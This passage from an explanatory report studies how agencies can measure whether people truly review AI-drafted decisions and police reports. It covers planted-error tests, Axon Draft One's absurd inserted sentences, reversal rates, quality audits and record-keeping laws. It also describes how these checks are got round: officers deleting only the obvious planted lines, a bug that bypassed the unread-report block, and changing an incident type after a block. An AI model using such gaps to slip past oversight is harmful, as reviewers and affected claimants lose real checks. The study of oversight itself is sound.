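The calculation assumes that the reviewer must accept or change a draft on a first impression. Adjudicators can do better by opening the exhibit and checking. A mistaken suspicion then wastes only a few minutes instead of spoiling a decision, so it makes sense to act on much weaker suspicions. A reviewer who treats a missed error as ten times as serious as a false alarm would stop to check 58 percent of the wrong drafts in the last row and 3.6 percent of the right ones. An agency can encourage checking by making exhibits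 quick to open from the draft and by allowing time for checks that find nothing.

The table also shows how a planted-error test can overstate the live catch rate. If half of the drafts in a test contain errors, the reviewer above would catch 84 percent of them, but only 17 percent of the errors in live work. A test with many errors measures how well people find errors when they expect them. To estimate the live catch rate, the agency has to keep planted errors rare. At a rate of 2 percent, it needs 1,000 drafts to include 20 planted errors.

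### The squirrels in Draft One

Draft One, from the police equipment company Axon, writes police reports from the audio of officers' body cameras. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), a department can already switch on a setting that inserts "obvious errors" throughout each draft. Examples include a sentence about an international spy network of highly trained squirrels and one about a criminal walking the plank in a community pool. The officer cannot submit the report or copy the finished draft until every such sentence is gone.

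ACLU (2024) counts this among the product's "purported safeguards," and the skepticism is fair because an officer can recognize that a line about squirrels running a spy ring is false without remembering the arrest. The officer could skim the page, delete that line and leave in a false statement about who threw the first punch. The feature can catch someone who does not read the draft at all, but it provides little evidence of whether someone who does read it compares it with what happened.

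It also discards most of the data it could provide. An officer who tries to submit an unread report is blocked, finds the planted sentences and submits again. The most useful figure would be the share of first attempts that still contained a planted sentence, but the audit entries that Axon lists cover only requests for drafts, signed acknowledgments, changes of settings and the handling of stored drafts, not blocked attempts. Even that figure could overstate how many officers failed to read the draft. The errors appear only after the officer moves the draft from a preview screen into the report, so someone who read the preview closely and saw no need to read it again would also be blocked.

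The block has failed at least once. EFF, a digital rights group that obtained police records about Draft One, found that Axon had told a Colorado department about a bug that let officers get around the safeguards against unread reports on at least three occasions. Few departments may be using the block, since Axon's chief executive said in a video that most agencies choose not to turn it on, according to a report quoted by the technology site Techdirt.

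Police in Heber City, Utah, ran a version of this test by accident in December 2025. Their report-writing software picked up the soundtrack of *The Princess and the Frog* from a nearby screen and wrote that an officer had turned into a frog. In remarks to a local station that Techdirt reprinted, a sergeant said this was when the department learned how important it is to correct the drafts. An absurd error can make people more careful for a while. But absurd errors are the easiest to notice, and a department that has seen only one of those knows nothing about any plausible errors in its reports.

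Draft One can also require officers to change between 10 and 40 percent of the words. Moved words count toward the total, so an officer could meet the minimum by rearranging paragraphs. Deleting planted errors does not count. Officers must also type their name under a statement that they have reviewed the report in detail. This is another self-report, and the officers least likely to have read the draft have the most reason to sign the statement quickly.

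### Testing without issuing a wrong decision

A tribunal can't let a false finding reach a claimant just to measure its reviewers. It can plant errors in three places, but the safer places make the test less realistic.

| Where the agency plants the error | Risk to a claimant | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Closed cases in a test session | None | Adjudicators know it is a test |
| Closed cases mixed into the normal queue | None, if the system cannot issue them | Adjudicators did not hold the hearing |
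| Live cases with a hold on release | Delay, and lingering influence from the error | The hold must never fail |

A test session is the natural place to start because it is cheap, harms nobody, and would quickly show whether adjudicators miss some kinds of error even when they are looking for errors. Their score in the test is best read as an upper limit on what they catch in ordinary work.

Mixing closed cases into the queue works well for officials who decide on paper, because they don't already know any of the cases. It works badly in Nevada, where referees hear the witnesses themselves and would notice at once that they hadn't heard these. They would also have no memory of the hearing to help them catch misstated testimony, so their scores would understate how well they catch such errors in their own cases.

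Live cases avoid both problems but need a strict procedure. The system keeps the clean draft and marks the altered one as a test. When the referee signs the decision, the system holds it instead of sending it to the parties. The referee then learns about the planted error, whether or not they caught it, and finishes the case from the clean draft. A second official confirms that the error is absent before the decision goes out. If any step fails, the case must stay on hold. Draft One's bug is a reason to have both a person and the software make that last check.

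Going back to the clean draft is safer than deleting the planted sentence from the signed one. A referee who has read that the worker ignored two warnings may have changed other findings to match, and those changes would remain after the deletion. Even with a clean draft, the referee may still remember the false claim. For live cases, the agency should therefore choose errors that cannot affect who wins, such as a citation to the wrong section of the statute, and use invented misconduct only in closed files.

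A referee who issues 30 decisions a month, with an error planted in one of every 20 drafts, would take more than a year to see 20 planted errors. An office of 12 such referees would see about 216 in a year, enough to estimate an office-wide catch rate of 75 percent to within about 6 percentage points.

Planting errors also changes the catch rate it is meant to measure. If 4 percent of drafts are already wrong, adding errors to another 5 percent more than doubles the number of mistakes referees see, and the prevalence effect suggests that they will catch a larger share. This is a benefit for an agency that keeps the tests running, as it is at airports, but an agency that stops after three months should expect the catch rate to fall.

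### What adjudicators might object to

Adjudicators may understandably resent an employer that slips false statements into their work. Announcing the program in advance would help a good deal. Airport screeners know that some of the threats on their screens are artificial, but the method still works because they don't know which ones. Adjudicators could also help write the errors, which would make the errors more realistic and give the people being tested less reason to call them tricks.

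Judges and hearing officers have a more serious concern about independence. If a manager decides what counts as an error and then scores adjudicators on finding it, the test could become a way to tell them how to decide cases. An agency can reduce this danger by planting only errors with one right answer, such as a date that contradicts the exhibit, and leaving out credibility, the weight of evidence and anything else on which careful people differ. But the test would then not measure how adjudicators review reasoning, where a fluent draft may be most persuasive. Reporting results for the office rather than for individuals would also help, and the intervals are wide enough to justify that anyway.

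The time required is also a fair objection. The Nevada agency estimates that review can take 10 to 30 minutes a case, so 20 closed files would take each referee between three and ten hours. Putting errors in live cases takes less extra time, because the referee has to decide those cases anyway, but each error adds a second look at the clean draft and some work for the official who checks it.

Adjudicators might also start hunting for the planted error and relax once they find it, leaving a real error later in the draft uncorrected. An agency can check for this by auditing a sample of the drafts in which adjudicators caught the planted error, and comparing the real errors left in them with those left in ordinary drafts. A rise in changes to clean drafts would be another warning sign, since it would suggest that adjudicators had begun to see planted errors that weren't there.

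## What later reversals reveal

Appeals can reveal errors without anyone having to plant them, because people affected by live decisions have a strong reason to look for mistakes. A worker who loses benefits may notice a wrong date or an overlooked letter and ask a higher body to overturn the decision. Agencies usually record the results of appeals, so the reversal rate is easy to compute. It is also easy to misread, because it can mean the share of appeals, or of all decisions, that ended in reversal.

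### Two reversal rates from the same errors

Suppose an office signs 1,000 denials that began as AI drafts, and 100 of them are still wrong after the adjudicators' review. Claimants appeal 5 percent of the wrong denials and 1 percent of the right ones, for a total of 5 + 9 = 14 appeals. The appeal body overturns 80 percent of the wrong denials it reviews and 5 percent of the right ones, for an average of 4 + 0.45 = 4.45 reversals.

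- **Share of appeals that succeed:** 4.45 ÷ 14 = 32%
- **Share of all denials reversed:** 4.45 ÷ 1,000 = 0.4%

The true error rate is 10 percent. One reversal rate is three times too high and the other more than 20 times too low.

In general, let *w* be the share of signed denials that are wrong. Claimants appeal a share *a* of the wrong denials and *b* of the right ones, and the appeal body overturns a share *s* of the wrong denials it sees and *t* of the right ones. Then:

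share of denials reversed = *w* × *a* × *s* + (1 − *w*) × *b* × *t*

share of appeals that succeed = share of denials reversed ÷ [*w* × *a* + (1 − *w*) × *b*]

Only *w* measures the quality of the signed decisions. The other four quantities depend on claimants and the appeal body. An agency that knows only its two reversal rates cannot work out *w*. The table keeps *b*, *s* and *t* at their earlier values and changes the rest.

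| | Original office | Same office after a legal aid clinic opens | Office with twice the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials per 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Share of wrong denials appealed | 5% | 20% | 2% |
| Appeals | 14 | 29 | 12 |
| Reversals | 4.45 | 16.45 | 3.6 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 32% | 57% | 30% |
| Share of all denials reversed | 0.4% | 1.6% | 0.4% |

The clinic makes the office look much worse, although the office's adjudicators work exactly as before. The office with twice as many errors looks about as good as the original office because fewer of the people it wrongs appeal.

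The share of all denials reversed on appeal gives a rough minimum for the error rate among denials, as long as the appeal body is usually right. The true rate may be much higher. Magesh and colleagues cite an estimate that 44 percent of denials in SNAP, the federal food aid program, are incorrect. Wrong grants are even harder to find this way, since the worker has no reason to appeal and the employer may choose not to.

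### Michigan's unappealed fraud findings

Learning how appealed decisions differ from the rest requires checking decisions that nobody appealed. Michigan checked such decisions after a scandal over MiDAS, the computer system its unemployment agency used to identify fraud. FOX 17 (2016) reported that the state launched MiDAS in late 2013 and designed it to run without human intervention. The state's auditor found that judges affirmed only 8 percent of the misrepresentation findings that came before them.

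The agency later reviewed more than 62,000 fraud penalties that people had not appealed. It reversed about 44,000 of them, or 71 percent, and planned to refund $20.8 million, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017).

Appealed findings were therefore overturned more often than unappealed ones, as one would expect if people with good cases are more likely to appeal. But most of the people who did not appeal also had good cases. If Michigan had divided successful appeals by all fraud findings, it would have counted those 44,000 penalties as correct.

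The gap between the two groups is only approximate. The 92 percent that judges did not affirm includes cases that ended in ways other than reversal, and the two reviews may cover different periods. The gap also depends on the mix of cases. The Associated Press (2017) reported that an earlier review found a 93 percent error rate among fraud findings made by the computer. Michigan's experience is also poor evidence about rubber-stamping, because the system was built to run without people and often no one reviewed its decisions. It is relevant to AI drafts only as a warning about unappealed decisions.

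### Denials in Medicare Advantage

American health insurance is a rare case with both reversal rates and an independent audit. Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to the government's Medicare program, and they often require doctors to get approval before treating a patient. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), a report by the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, examined cases where the plans refused approval.

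In 2018 insurers denied 1.5 million of these requests and overturned 86,193 of the denials on appeal, or 5.7 percent of all denials. Between 2014 and 2016 insurers overturned about 75 percent of the denials that patients and providers appealed. That figure also includes refusals to pay for past treatment.

The inspectors drew a random sample of 250 denials that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019. Coding experts read every file, and physicians examined the medical records in some of them. The inspectors estimated that 13 percent of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules, with a margin of error of roughly 4 percentage points. The audited rate falls between the two reversal rates, as it does in the worked example, although the rates are not all from the same year.

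Reversals have since become more common. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients and providers appealed 11.5 percent of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7 percent of those. These reversals amount to 81 percent of appealed denials, 9 percent of all denials, and 0.7 percent of all requests, so an insurer's critics can correctly cite the first figure and its defenders either of the others.

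The rates also vary widely by insurer and type of care. At Kaiser, patients and providers appealed 1.6 percent of denials and won 51 percent of those appeals, while Centene overturned 95.5 percent of appealed denials. For skilled nursing facilities, HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) found that patients and providers appealed 18 percent of denials in June 2024 and that insurers overturned 95 percent of those. Insurers therefore overturned 17 percent of all such denials, a much higher minimum than in most of these examples. A summary of the companion report in ADvancing States' *Office of Evaluation and Inspections Data Briefs* gives overturn rates of 36 percent of appeals for long-term hospitals and 43 percent for rehabilitation facilities, where the rate ranged from 14 to 86 percent depending on the insurer.

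AHIP, the insurers' trade group, replied that providers often win on appeal by adding information that was missing at first, according to Becker's *Health plans challenge OIG's MA post-acute findings*. This is the insurers' best argument, and KFF also raises the possibility. It cannot explain all the errors, because the 2022 audit found that insurers had blamed some denials on missing documents when the file already contained enough to approve the request.

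Their other replies are weaker. The Better Medicare Alliance told MedCity News (2026) that the data were from 2024 and that health plans had since dropped the approval requirement for about 6.5 million requests. That may spare many patients a denial, but it doesn't show whether the 2024 denials were right. After the earlier audit, AHIP pointed out that plans had approved 95 percent of requests, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022). If 13 percent of the denials were wrong, insurers wrongly refused about 0.65 percent of all requests. That percentage is a fair description of the whole program, but it doesn't change the number of patients wrongly refused.

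None of these figures isolates the effect of AI, because insurers report totals for each contract without separating the denials in which software played a part. The insurers also rule on these appeals themselves, whereas a benefits claimant can usually appeal to a separate body.

### Delay, new evidence and deference

Even if every claimant appealed, reversals would be an imperfect measure of review because appeals can take years. According to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (2019), a veteran's disputed claim for benefits took an average of seven years to resolve. At that pace, an agency that replaced its drafting model every year would have retired each model before learning from appeals how it had performed.

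Delays in appeals also make new tools look better than they are. If half of all successful appeals take more than a year, only about half of the eventual reversals will have happened a year after a tool's first decisions. An agency should group reversals by the date of the original decision and compare only groups that have had the same amount of time to go through the appeal system.

Reversals based on new evidence are a separate problem. In the warehouse case, suppose the worker finds a doctor's letter after the referee has ruled, and the appeal body accepts it and grants benefits. The referee's decision was sound on the evidence available at the time, so the reversal doesn't show that the referee reviewed the draft carelessly.

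Veterans' cases show how often a later win can rest on new evidence. The Board of Veterans' Appeals reviews benefit decisions by the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), and a specialized federal court reviews the Board. The court rarely reverses and usually affirms or remands, which means sending the case back for more work without deciding who should win. In *Misunderstanding Chenery and the Problem of Reasons-or-Bases Review*, Ridgway and Ames (2018) describe the outcomes of 225 issues that the court remanded in early 2011. Veterans eventually won on 92 of them, but 60 of those wins rested on evidence added after the remand. They won the other 32, or 14 percent of the 225, on the evidence the Board already had. Many veterans first hire a lawyer when they go to court, which may explain why so much evidence arrives late.

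An agency can record whether each reversal rested on the original file or on something new, because only reversals on the original file can count against the adjudicator's review.

When courts defer to referees, as Nevada's district courts must, reversals miss real errors rather than count correct decisions as errors. Suppose such a court overturned only 20 percent of the wrong denials it reviewed and 1 percent of the correct ones. In the worked example, 8 percent of appeals would then succeed and the court would reverse 0.1 percent of all denials, although the error rate would still be 10 percent.

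The rule makes factual errors the hardest to correct on appeal. A court can correct a referee who applied the wrong statute, but if the referee signed a draft that leaves out the employer's phone log, that mistake may stand.

### Quality scores at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

Many agencies score their own decisions. The Board of Veterans' Appeals is a good place to check whether high scores go with few reversals, because its staff attorneys write decisions that judges sign, an arrangement that resembles AI drafting.

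For years the Board also had a separate team of attorneys check a random 5 to 10 percent of drafts before the decisions went out. When the team found a legal error, it wrote a memo asking the judge to correct it. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) treated this as a natural experiment. Because the drafts were chosen at random, any later difference between checked and unchecked decisions must have come from the check or from chance. Across nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016, the check had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the court remanded.

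Meanwhile, the Board reported an accuracy rate of 91 to 95 percent. When the team found no errors in a decision and the veteran appealed, the case still came back nearly three-quarters of the time, according to Stanford News.

These two figures are more compatible than they seem. If veterans took one decision in 20 to court, a 75 percent remand rate would affect fewer than 4 percent of all decisions. The extra check's lack of effect is more informative, and the accuracy rate helps explain it. If a team finds errors in only 5 to 9 percent of drafts, it can lower a remand rate near 75 percent by only about 5 to 9 percentage points, even if judges fix every error. Ho and colleagues concluded from internal records that the program was probably ineffective by design, because correcting more errors would have lowered the score. *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, by Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues,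 argues that the Board used the program to reassure Congress with "the appearance of accuracy."

A later audit found much the same pattern. Elizabeth Curda of GAO told a House subcommittee (*VA Disability Benefits*, 2023) that the Board's reviewers had found errors in 144 of the 1,779 drafts they sampled under the newer of its two appeal systems in fiscal year 2022, an accuracy rate of 91.9 percent. Over the four years to 2022, the court fully or partly remanded more than 80 percent of the cases that veterans appealed. CCK Law, a firm that represents veterans, still puts the share at about 80 percent.

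The Board's scoring rules are lenient. Reviewers count only errors they consider "undebatable," and most of the team and its chief must agree before they send the judge a feedback memo. The judge can ignore the memo, and the Board does not track whether anyone corrects the error before the veteran receives the decision. The Board had also lost the original error data for two of the four years that GAO examined.

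Board officials gave GAO a serious defense. They said that most remands fault the explanation rather than the result, the legal standard for an adequate explanation is subjective, and many remands come out of mediation, without a judge examining the case. Ridgway and Ames support the point about subjectivity. In fiscal year 2016, one judge on the court remanded 26 percent of issues and another 60 percent, a gap that seems too wide for differences between the cases to explain. Ames used to run the Board's quality review office and also co-wrote both studies that criticize it, so this criticism of the court is not simply an outsider's attack.

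A remand for poor reasoning is still relevant to whether anyone reviewed the draft. Adjudicators are supposed to check a draft's reasoning, so a judge who signs an inadequate explanation has let a fault through even if the veteran would have lost anyway. Court officials also told GAO that when both sides agree to a remand, VA is generally acknowledging a factual or legal error or a need for more information. Agencies should therefore record remands for poor reasoning separately from changed results and not dismiss them as technicalities.

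### Comparing drafted and undrafted cases

Comparing two reversal rates can reveal more about AI drafting than a single rate, which reveals little. The most useful comparison assigns cases at random, so that adjudicators receive an AI draft in half of them and write the decision unaided in the other half. Both groups then contain similar claimants and disputes, and any appeals go to the same body.

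Comparing decisions made with the new tool to last year's decisions is a poor way to measure the tool's effect. In the Colorado trial, this comparison would have made an improvement look like an effect of the tool, when adjudicators working without AI achieved it too.

In the random comparison, each case should stay in its assigned group even if the adjudicator discards the draft. Otherwise, the hardest cases may leave the drafted group. The agency should also compare reversals as a share of all decisions, because the draft may change who appeals. A fluent denial may persuade a worker with a good case to give up, while a notice that AI wrote the draft may prompt one with a weak case to appeal. Such changes can make even the share of all decisions misleading, so the agency should report appeal rates as well.

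Reversals are also rare, so the comparison needs many cases. If AI drafting raised the share of denials that are wrong from 10 to 20 percent, and claimants and the appeal body behaved as in the worked example, reversals would rise from 0.4 to 0.8 percent of denials. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that rise, the agency would need about 6,400 denials in each group. An office of 12 referees who each issued 30 denials a month would take about three years to produce both groups.

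Comparing reversal rates with and without AI drafts would measure drafting and review together. If reversals were higher with AI drafts, adjudicators would be letting through more errors than they make when they write alone. If the rates were similar, the review might be good, or the drafts might be so good that review hardly mattered.

### Why edited drafts can look worse

Reversal rates for decisions whose drafts the adjudicator edited and those the adjudicator signed unchanged are difficult to compare fairly, because adjudicators choose which drafts to edit and probably edit more when the case is hard. An agency might still prefer this comparison because it needs no experiment, and more reversals among the unchanged drafts would seem to point to rubber-stamping.

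In a hypothetical set of 1,000 decisions, 800 are easy and 200 are hard. Adjudicators edit 20 percent of the easy drafts and 80 percent of the hard ones. In this simplified example, the losing side always appeals and the appeal body is always right.

| | Signed unchanged | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Easy cases reversed | 32 of 640 (5%) | 4 of 160 (2.5%) |
| Hard cases reversed | 16 of 40 (40%) | 32 of 160 (20%) |
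| All cases reversed | 48 of 680 (7.1%) | 36 of 320 (11.3%) |

Among both easy and hard cases, edited drafts are reversed half as often as unchanged ones. Their combined reversal rate is higher because half of the edited drafts are hard cases, compared with only 6 percent of the unchanged ones. A manager who saw only the combined rates in the bottom row might tell adjudicators to stop editing.

The agency can correct for this by comparing cases of similar difficulty, then weighting both groups to the same mix of easy and hard cases. If each group had 800 easy and 200 hard cases, the reversal rate would be 12 percent for unchanged drafts and 6 percent for edited ones. The agency has to judge difficulty from facts that exist before the draft, such as the number of issues, witnesses and exhibits. Using the amount of editing as a sign of difficulty would make the comparison circular.

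Even then, the comparison is weak. Careful adjudicators edit flawed drafts and leave sound ones alone, so within any level of difficulty the unchanged drafts may have been better to begin with. A low reversal rate among unchanged drafts could then result from either good review or easy cases. An agency gets a more reliable comparison by assigning the amount of review at random, for example by allowing an extra 20 minutes for half of the drafts. The Board of Veterans' Appeals did something similar when it randomly chose which drafts got a further check.

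### Auditing a random sample

A random audit does not depend on who appeals, because the agency selects the decisions to examine. A worker who gave up after a denial is as likely to be sampled as one who went to court, and the audit finds wrong grants as well as wrong denials.

Magesh and colleagues describe quarterly audits of initial unemployment decisions, which check whether staff applied the law correctly and gave adequate reasons. An agency could audit a sample of its AI-drafted appeal decisions in the same way.

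Auditors should score the disposition, findings, legal rule and reasoning separately, because in a single total score, points for clear, orderly prose could offset a wrong finding.

A random sample can still be scored leniently. The Board of Veterans' Appeals drew its samples at random, but its definition of an error still produced a flattering number. The Medicare audit is a better model because the inspectors did not work for the insurers and physicians reviewed the underlying medical records. For benefit decisions, someone from outside the office could make an independent second decision using only the file as it stood on the day of signing, so that the adjudicator is not blamed for evidence that arrived later.

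Detecting a rise in wrong denials from 10 to 20 percent takes about 200 denials in each group if the agency audits them, compared with about 6,400 if it waits for appeals. Auditing takes much more work per case because someone has to read each file, but the agency can have results within weeks.

An agency worried that adjudicators sign drafts unread can sample more heavily from unchanged drafts, if it corrects for this when calculating the overall error rate. Suppose it audits 200 decisions that adjudicators signed unchanged and 200 that they edited, and finds 20 wrong in the unchanged group and 10 in the edited one. If adjudicators leave 70% of all drafts unchanged, the office's error rate is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 5% = 8.5%, rather than the 7.5% found by pooling the two samples.

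## The records needed to compute the measures

An auditor can compare a draft with the signed decision only if the agency still has the draft. If the software overwrites the draft as the adjudicator edits, nobody can reliably recreate it, because a language model may write something different from the same case file. The agency therefore needs an audit log, a time-stamped record of what the system produced and what each person viewed, changed and signed.

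### Fields for each measure

The table lists the records an agency has to save for each measure. Every measure also requires a case number and a code for the adjudicator.

| Measure | Fields it needs |
|---|---|
| Unedited rate and edit distance | Untouched first draft, signed text |
| Rate of substantive revision | The same two texts, plus a label for each edit |
| Outcome-change rate | Disposition of each issue in the draft and in the signed decision |
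| Review time against the reading floor | First draft, times of opening, editing and signing |
| Share of key exhibits opened | List of exhibits, log of exhibits viewed |
| Catch rate in a planted-error test | Marker for test cases, clean draft, altered draft, signed text |
| Catch rate in live work | First draft, signed text, case file as it stood at signing, audit result for both texts |
| Switch fraction and self-reliance | Disposition the adjudicator recorded before seeing the draft, both later dispositions, audit result |
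| Reversal rates | Signed disposition, whether anyone appealed, appeal result, whether it rested on new evidence |
| Effect of the form on changes | Reasons for changing and for accepting, version of the form |
| Comparison between adjudicators | Any of the above, plus how the agency assigned the case |
| Comparison over time | Any of the above, plus model version, instructions and documents supplied |

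The log should include the model version because a vendor can replace the model without the adjudicators noticing. If the change rate halves in March and the log records a new version that month, better drafts become a more likely explanation for the drop. The log should also list the documents supplied to the tool, which helps trace an error to its cause. If a draft ignores an exhibit, a reader can't tell from the draft alone whether the tool misread the exhibit or never received it, and the agency would fix those faults in different ways.

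Adjudicators must not see the marker that identifies test cases, but whoever computes the rates for ordinary drafts needs it to exclude those cases. Suppose adjudicators change 4 percent of ordinary drafts and 75 percent of test drafts, which contain planted errors. If one draft in 20 is a test and the agency forgets to exclude the tests, it will compute a change rate of 7.55 percent instead of 4 percent.

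The log of exhibits viewed records only that someone opened a file, not whether they read it. It also omits paper copies and anything the adjudicator studied at the hearing. The reasons adjudicators give are self-reports, although an auditor can check a reason that cites a particular exhibit.

### One case through the log

In the invented warehouse case, the draft denied benefits after finding three unexplained absences, and the referee corrected it. The log might look like this:

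| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| First draft | 1,200 words, three unexplained absences |
| Signed text | One unexplained absence, 90 words edited |
| Disposition | Draft: denied. Signed: granted |
| Model and inputs | Version 4, standard instructions, hearing transcript, Exhibits 1 to 3 |
| Times | Opened 9:10, first edit 9:24, signed 9:41 |
| Exhibits viewed | Exhibit 2 (written warning), Exhibit 4 (phone log) |
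| Reason for change | "Exhibit 4 shows calls on two of the three days" |
| Assignment | Random, among 12 referees |
| Planted error | No |
| Later results | Employer appealed and lost on the original file; no audit |

The edit distance is 90 words, or 7.5 percent of the draft. The case counts as a substantive revision and as a change from denial to grant. At 240 words a minute, the reading floor is five minutes, and the referee had the draft open for 31 minutes. The case does not count toward the catch rate in planted-error tests, and it would count toward the live catch rate only if an auditor confirmed that the draft was wrong.

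The record of inputs shows that the tool received Exhibits 1 to 3 but not the phone log, so a better model would have made the same mistake. The agency needs to fix the step that sends documents to the tool. It could not have learned this from the two texts alone.

Suppose the referee had signed the draft unchanged at 9:41 without opening Exhibit 4. The review time would still look adequate. The only unusual thing in the records would be the lack of an entry for opening Exhibit 4, in a case that depends on whether the worker called in. The referee might have remembered the phone log from the hearing, so the missing entry is only a reason to pull the file and compare one finding with one exhibit.

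### The smallest useful set

An agency with very limited resources should keep the unedited first draft, the signed text and a case number that links both to the case file and to any appeal. Someone can later identify the dispositions in the texts, label the edits and audit a sample against the file, but can't recover a draft that was lost.

Auditors need the drafts to tell whether referees caught many errors or none. Suppose they check 300 cases and find that 21 signed decisions are wrong. If they also check the drafts, they might find that 30 were wrong, and that referees corrected 10 of these and introduced an error into one correct draft. The catch rate would then be 33 percent, although with only 30 wrong drafts the true rate could be from about 17 to 53 percent.

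The times of opening and signing should come next, because they are easy to record and also can't be recovered later. All these records need little storage. A 1,200-word draft takes up about seven kilobytes as plain text, so 100,000 drafts would fit on a cheap memory stick. The main costs are controlling access, answering requests for the records and paying people to read a sample.

### What two hospitals could and could not measure

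In the UC Davis pilot, the vendor supplied the editing data. Taylor and colleagues received an average for each doctor, but they report that technical issues limited the note-by-note figures to about one note in eight. Family practice and internal medicine accounted for 97 percent of the notes with figures, and dermatology, endocrinology, and obstetrics and gynecology had none. The pilot's unedited rate therefore mostly reflects those two specialties.

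The vendor's figure was also only a percentage. A researcher who distrusts the formula behind a percentage needs both the AI draft and the final decision to calculate a better one.

UC Irvine's hospital kept both draft and final wording in the audit trails of its own record system, and Cho and colleagues recovered them for 34,726 visits between December 2023 and April 2025. Irvine researchers have since used the hospital's paired texts to study medical vocabulary, hedging and stigmatizing language. They didn't have to choose those questions before the records were made, whereas with a vendor's statistic, researchers can answer only the question the vendor chose.

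When an agency buys a drafting tool, the contract should ensure that every draft is stored in the agency's own systems in a readable format, so that the agency doesn't have to request drafts from the vendor.

### How Draft One treats first drafts

Police departments that use Draft One, Axon's report-writing software, had even fewer records than UC Davis. In July 2025 EFF reported that the software did not save its first draft. The officer edited the text and copied it into the police report, and the original disappeared when the window closed. An Axon product manager had told a roundtable that this was "by design," because the company did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers and for prosecutors.

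Another Axon official argued that nobody expects an officer with a word processor to save every version. EFF replied that a word-processor draft has one author, while a Draft One report passes from Axon's software to an officer and so amounts to two records. EFF is right for the purpose of measuring review, because comparing the software's draft with the officer's report shows what the officer changed in the AI-generated text. Comparing two drafts that the officer wrote alone would show only how the officer writes.

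The logs that EFF examined recorded little more than that an officer had requested a draft and signed the acknowledgment. Some departments could not count their AI-drafted reports. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to list them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000, but only because each contained a disclosure that staff could search for.

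Axon had records that its customers lacked. When police in Frederick, Colorado, struggled to find their AI-drafted reports, the company exported a list from its internal records. Axon's *FAQ* (2025) also describes an opt-out program in which a language model compares each draft with the submitted report and summarizes the edits for product improvement. Axon may keep those summaries for seven years. Comparing drafts with final reports was therefore technically possible, even though departments had no first drafts of their own to check.

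A California law then required a change. KVPR's *New state law requires additional safeguards when police use generative AI* (2025) reported that Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, Senate Bill 524, in October 2025. An Axon spokesperson told the station that the company would comply. Fresno's police department said that Draft One already produced the audit trail the law required, but that the department was still working with Axon on storing the first draft.

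Axon has since added a setting that retains original drafts, announced for December 2025 and available only in the United States. It is off by default, so a department still keeps no drafts unless it turns the setting on. Axon says this default avoids storing drafts before a department has updated its policies.

Even with the setting on, the record has holes:

- The software saves the draft as it stood before the officer inserted it into the report, and none of the edited versions.
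- Officers can type or dictate extra details before the software writes anything. The log notes that they did so but does not store the words, so a sentence with no source in the audio might come from the officer or from the model's invention.
- Departments can have drafts deleted along with the body-camera evidence. Axon warns them not to choose this if they must keep reports for longer than the evidence.
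- If someone redacts a narrative while partly sealing a case, the software deletes the whole original draft.

By default, when a department creates a new user role, people in that role can read transcripts and use Draft One but cannot watch the recordings until an administrator allows it. An officer in such a role can check the draft against the transcript but cannot check the transcript against the recording. A benefits agency should make sure that its referees can open every exhibit the tool used.

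The event log does record the incident type an officer entered with each request. Departments can block Draft One for certain incidents, so a supervisor can use the log to see when the software blocked an officer who then changed the incident type and got a draft.

### What the law requires agencies to keep

Since January 1, 2026, California's *Penal Code section 13663*, which SB 524 created, has required law enforcement agencies to keep the first draft of a police report written with AI for as long as they keep the official report. The law defines that draft as the initial narrative "produced solely by artificial intelligence." The agency must also keep an audit trail that identifies at least the person who used the AI and any footage the AI drew on. The officer must sign the report to verify that the facts are correct.

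These records would be enough to compute an unedited rate and an edit distance, and to audit a sample. They would not support a reading-time measure, because the law does not require agencies to record when a draft was opened or edited. According to the police union group PORAC, the original bill would have made agencies retain every AI-generated draft, interim version and final report, which the group called a serious administrative burden and a source of liability. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill, *SB 524* (2025), confirms that amendments narrowed the audit trail and limited some provisions to first drafts. The amendments removed little that is needed to measure review, because the first draft and the signed report are the two versions that matter most.

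Utah also passed a law in 2025 that requires notice when AI helped write a police report, according to *Axon trades Tasers for tech in software and AI push* (2025), an article from the City University of New York's journalism school. The law, SB 180, also requires officers to certify that they reviewed the report for accuracy and departments to adopt a policy on generative AI, but it does not require them to keep the draft.

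The EU AI Act classifies as high-risk the systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits and those that help courts apply the law to facts. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that people can spot risks and monitor how the system operates. It sets minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, and not for tools that draft benefit decisions. Those fields include the start and end of each use and the identity of the people who verified a match.

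The Act does not mention drafts in these provisions. Under non-binding guidance from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), a record can include the system's inputs and predictions, so a drafting tool's log could well include the draft. The retention rules, which AESIA also reproduces, require both the provider and the organization using the system to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The period must suit the system's purpose, and six months is too short for decisions that claimants may still be appealing years later.

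Article 14 of the Act requires designers to make it possible for the people overseeing a system to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias and override its output. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Meeting these duties does not produce evidence that anyone used that authority in a particular case.

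None of this applies yet to benefits agencies or courts. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives December 2, 2027, as the start date for these high-risk systems, after amendments postponed it.

Brazil's National Council of Justice, which oversees the country's courts, adopted Resolution 615 in March 2025. It lets judges choose whether to mention in a ruling that generative AI helped write it, but requires the court's internal system to record the use of AI automatically for statistics, monitoring and possible audits. A Brazilian court could therefore list its AI-assisted rulings without the trouble Lafayette's police had in listing their AI-drafted reports, but the record does not preserve what the AI wrote.

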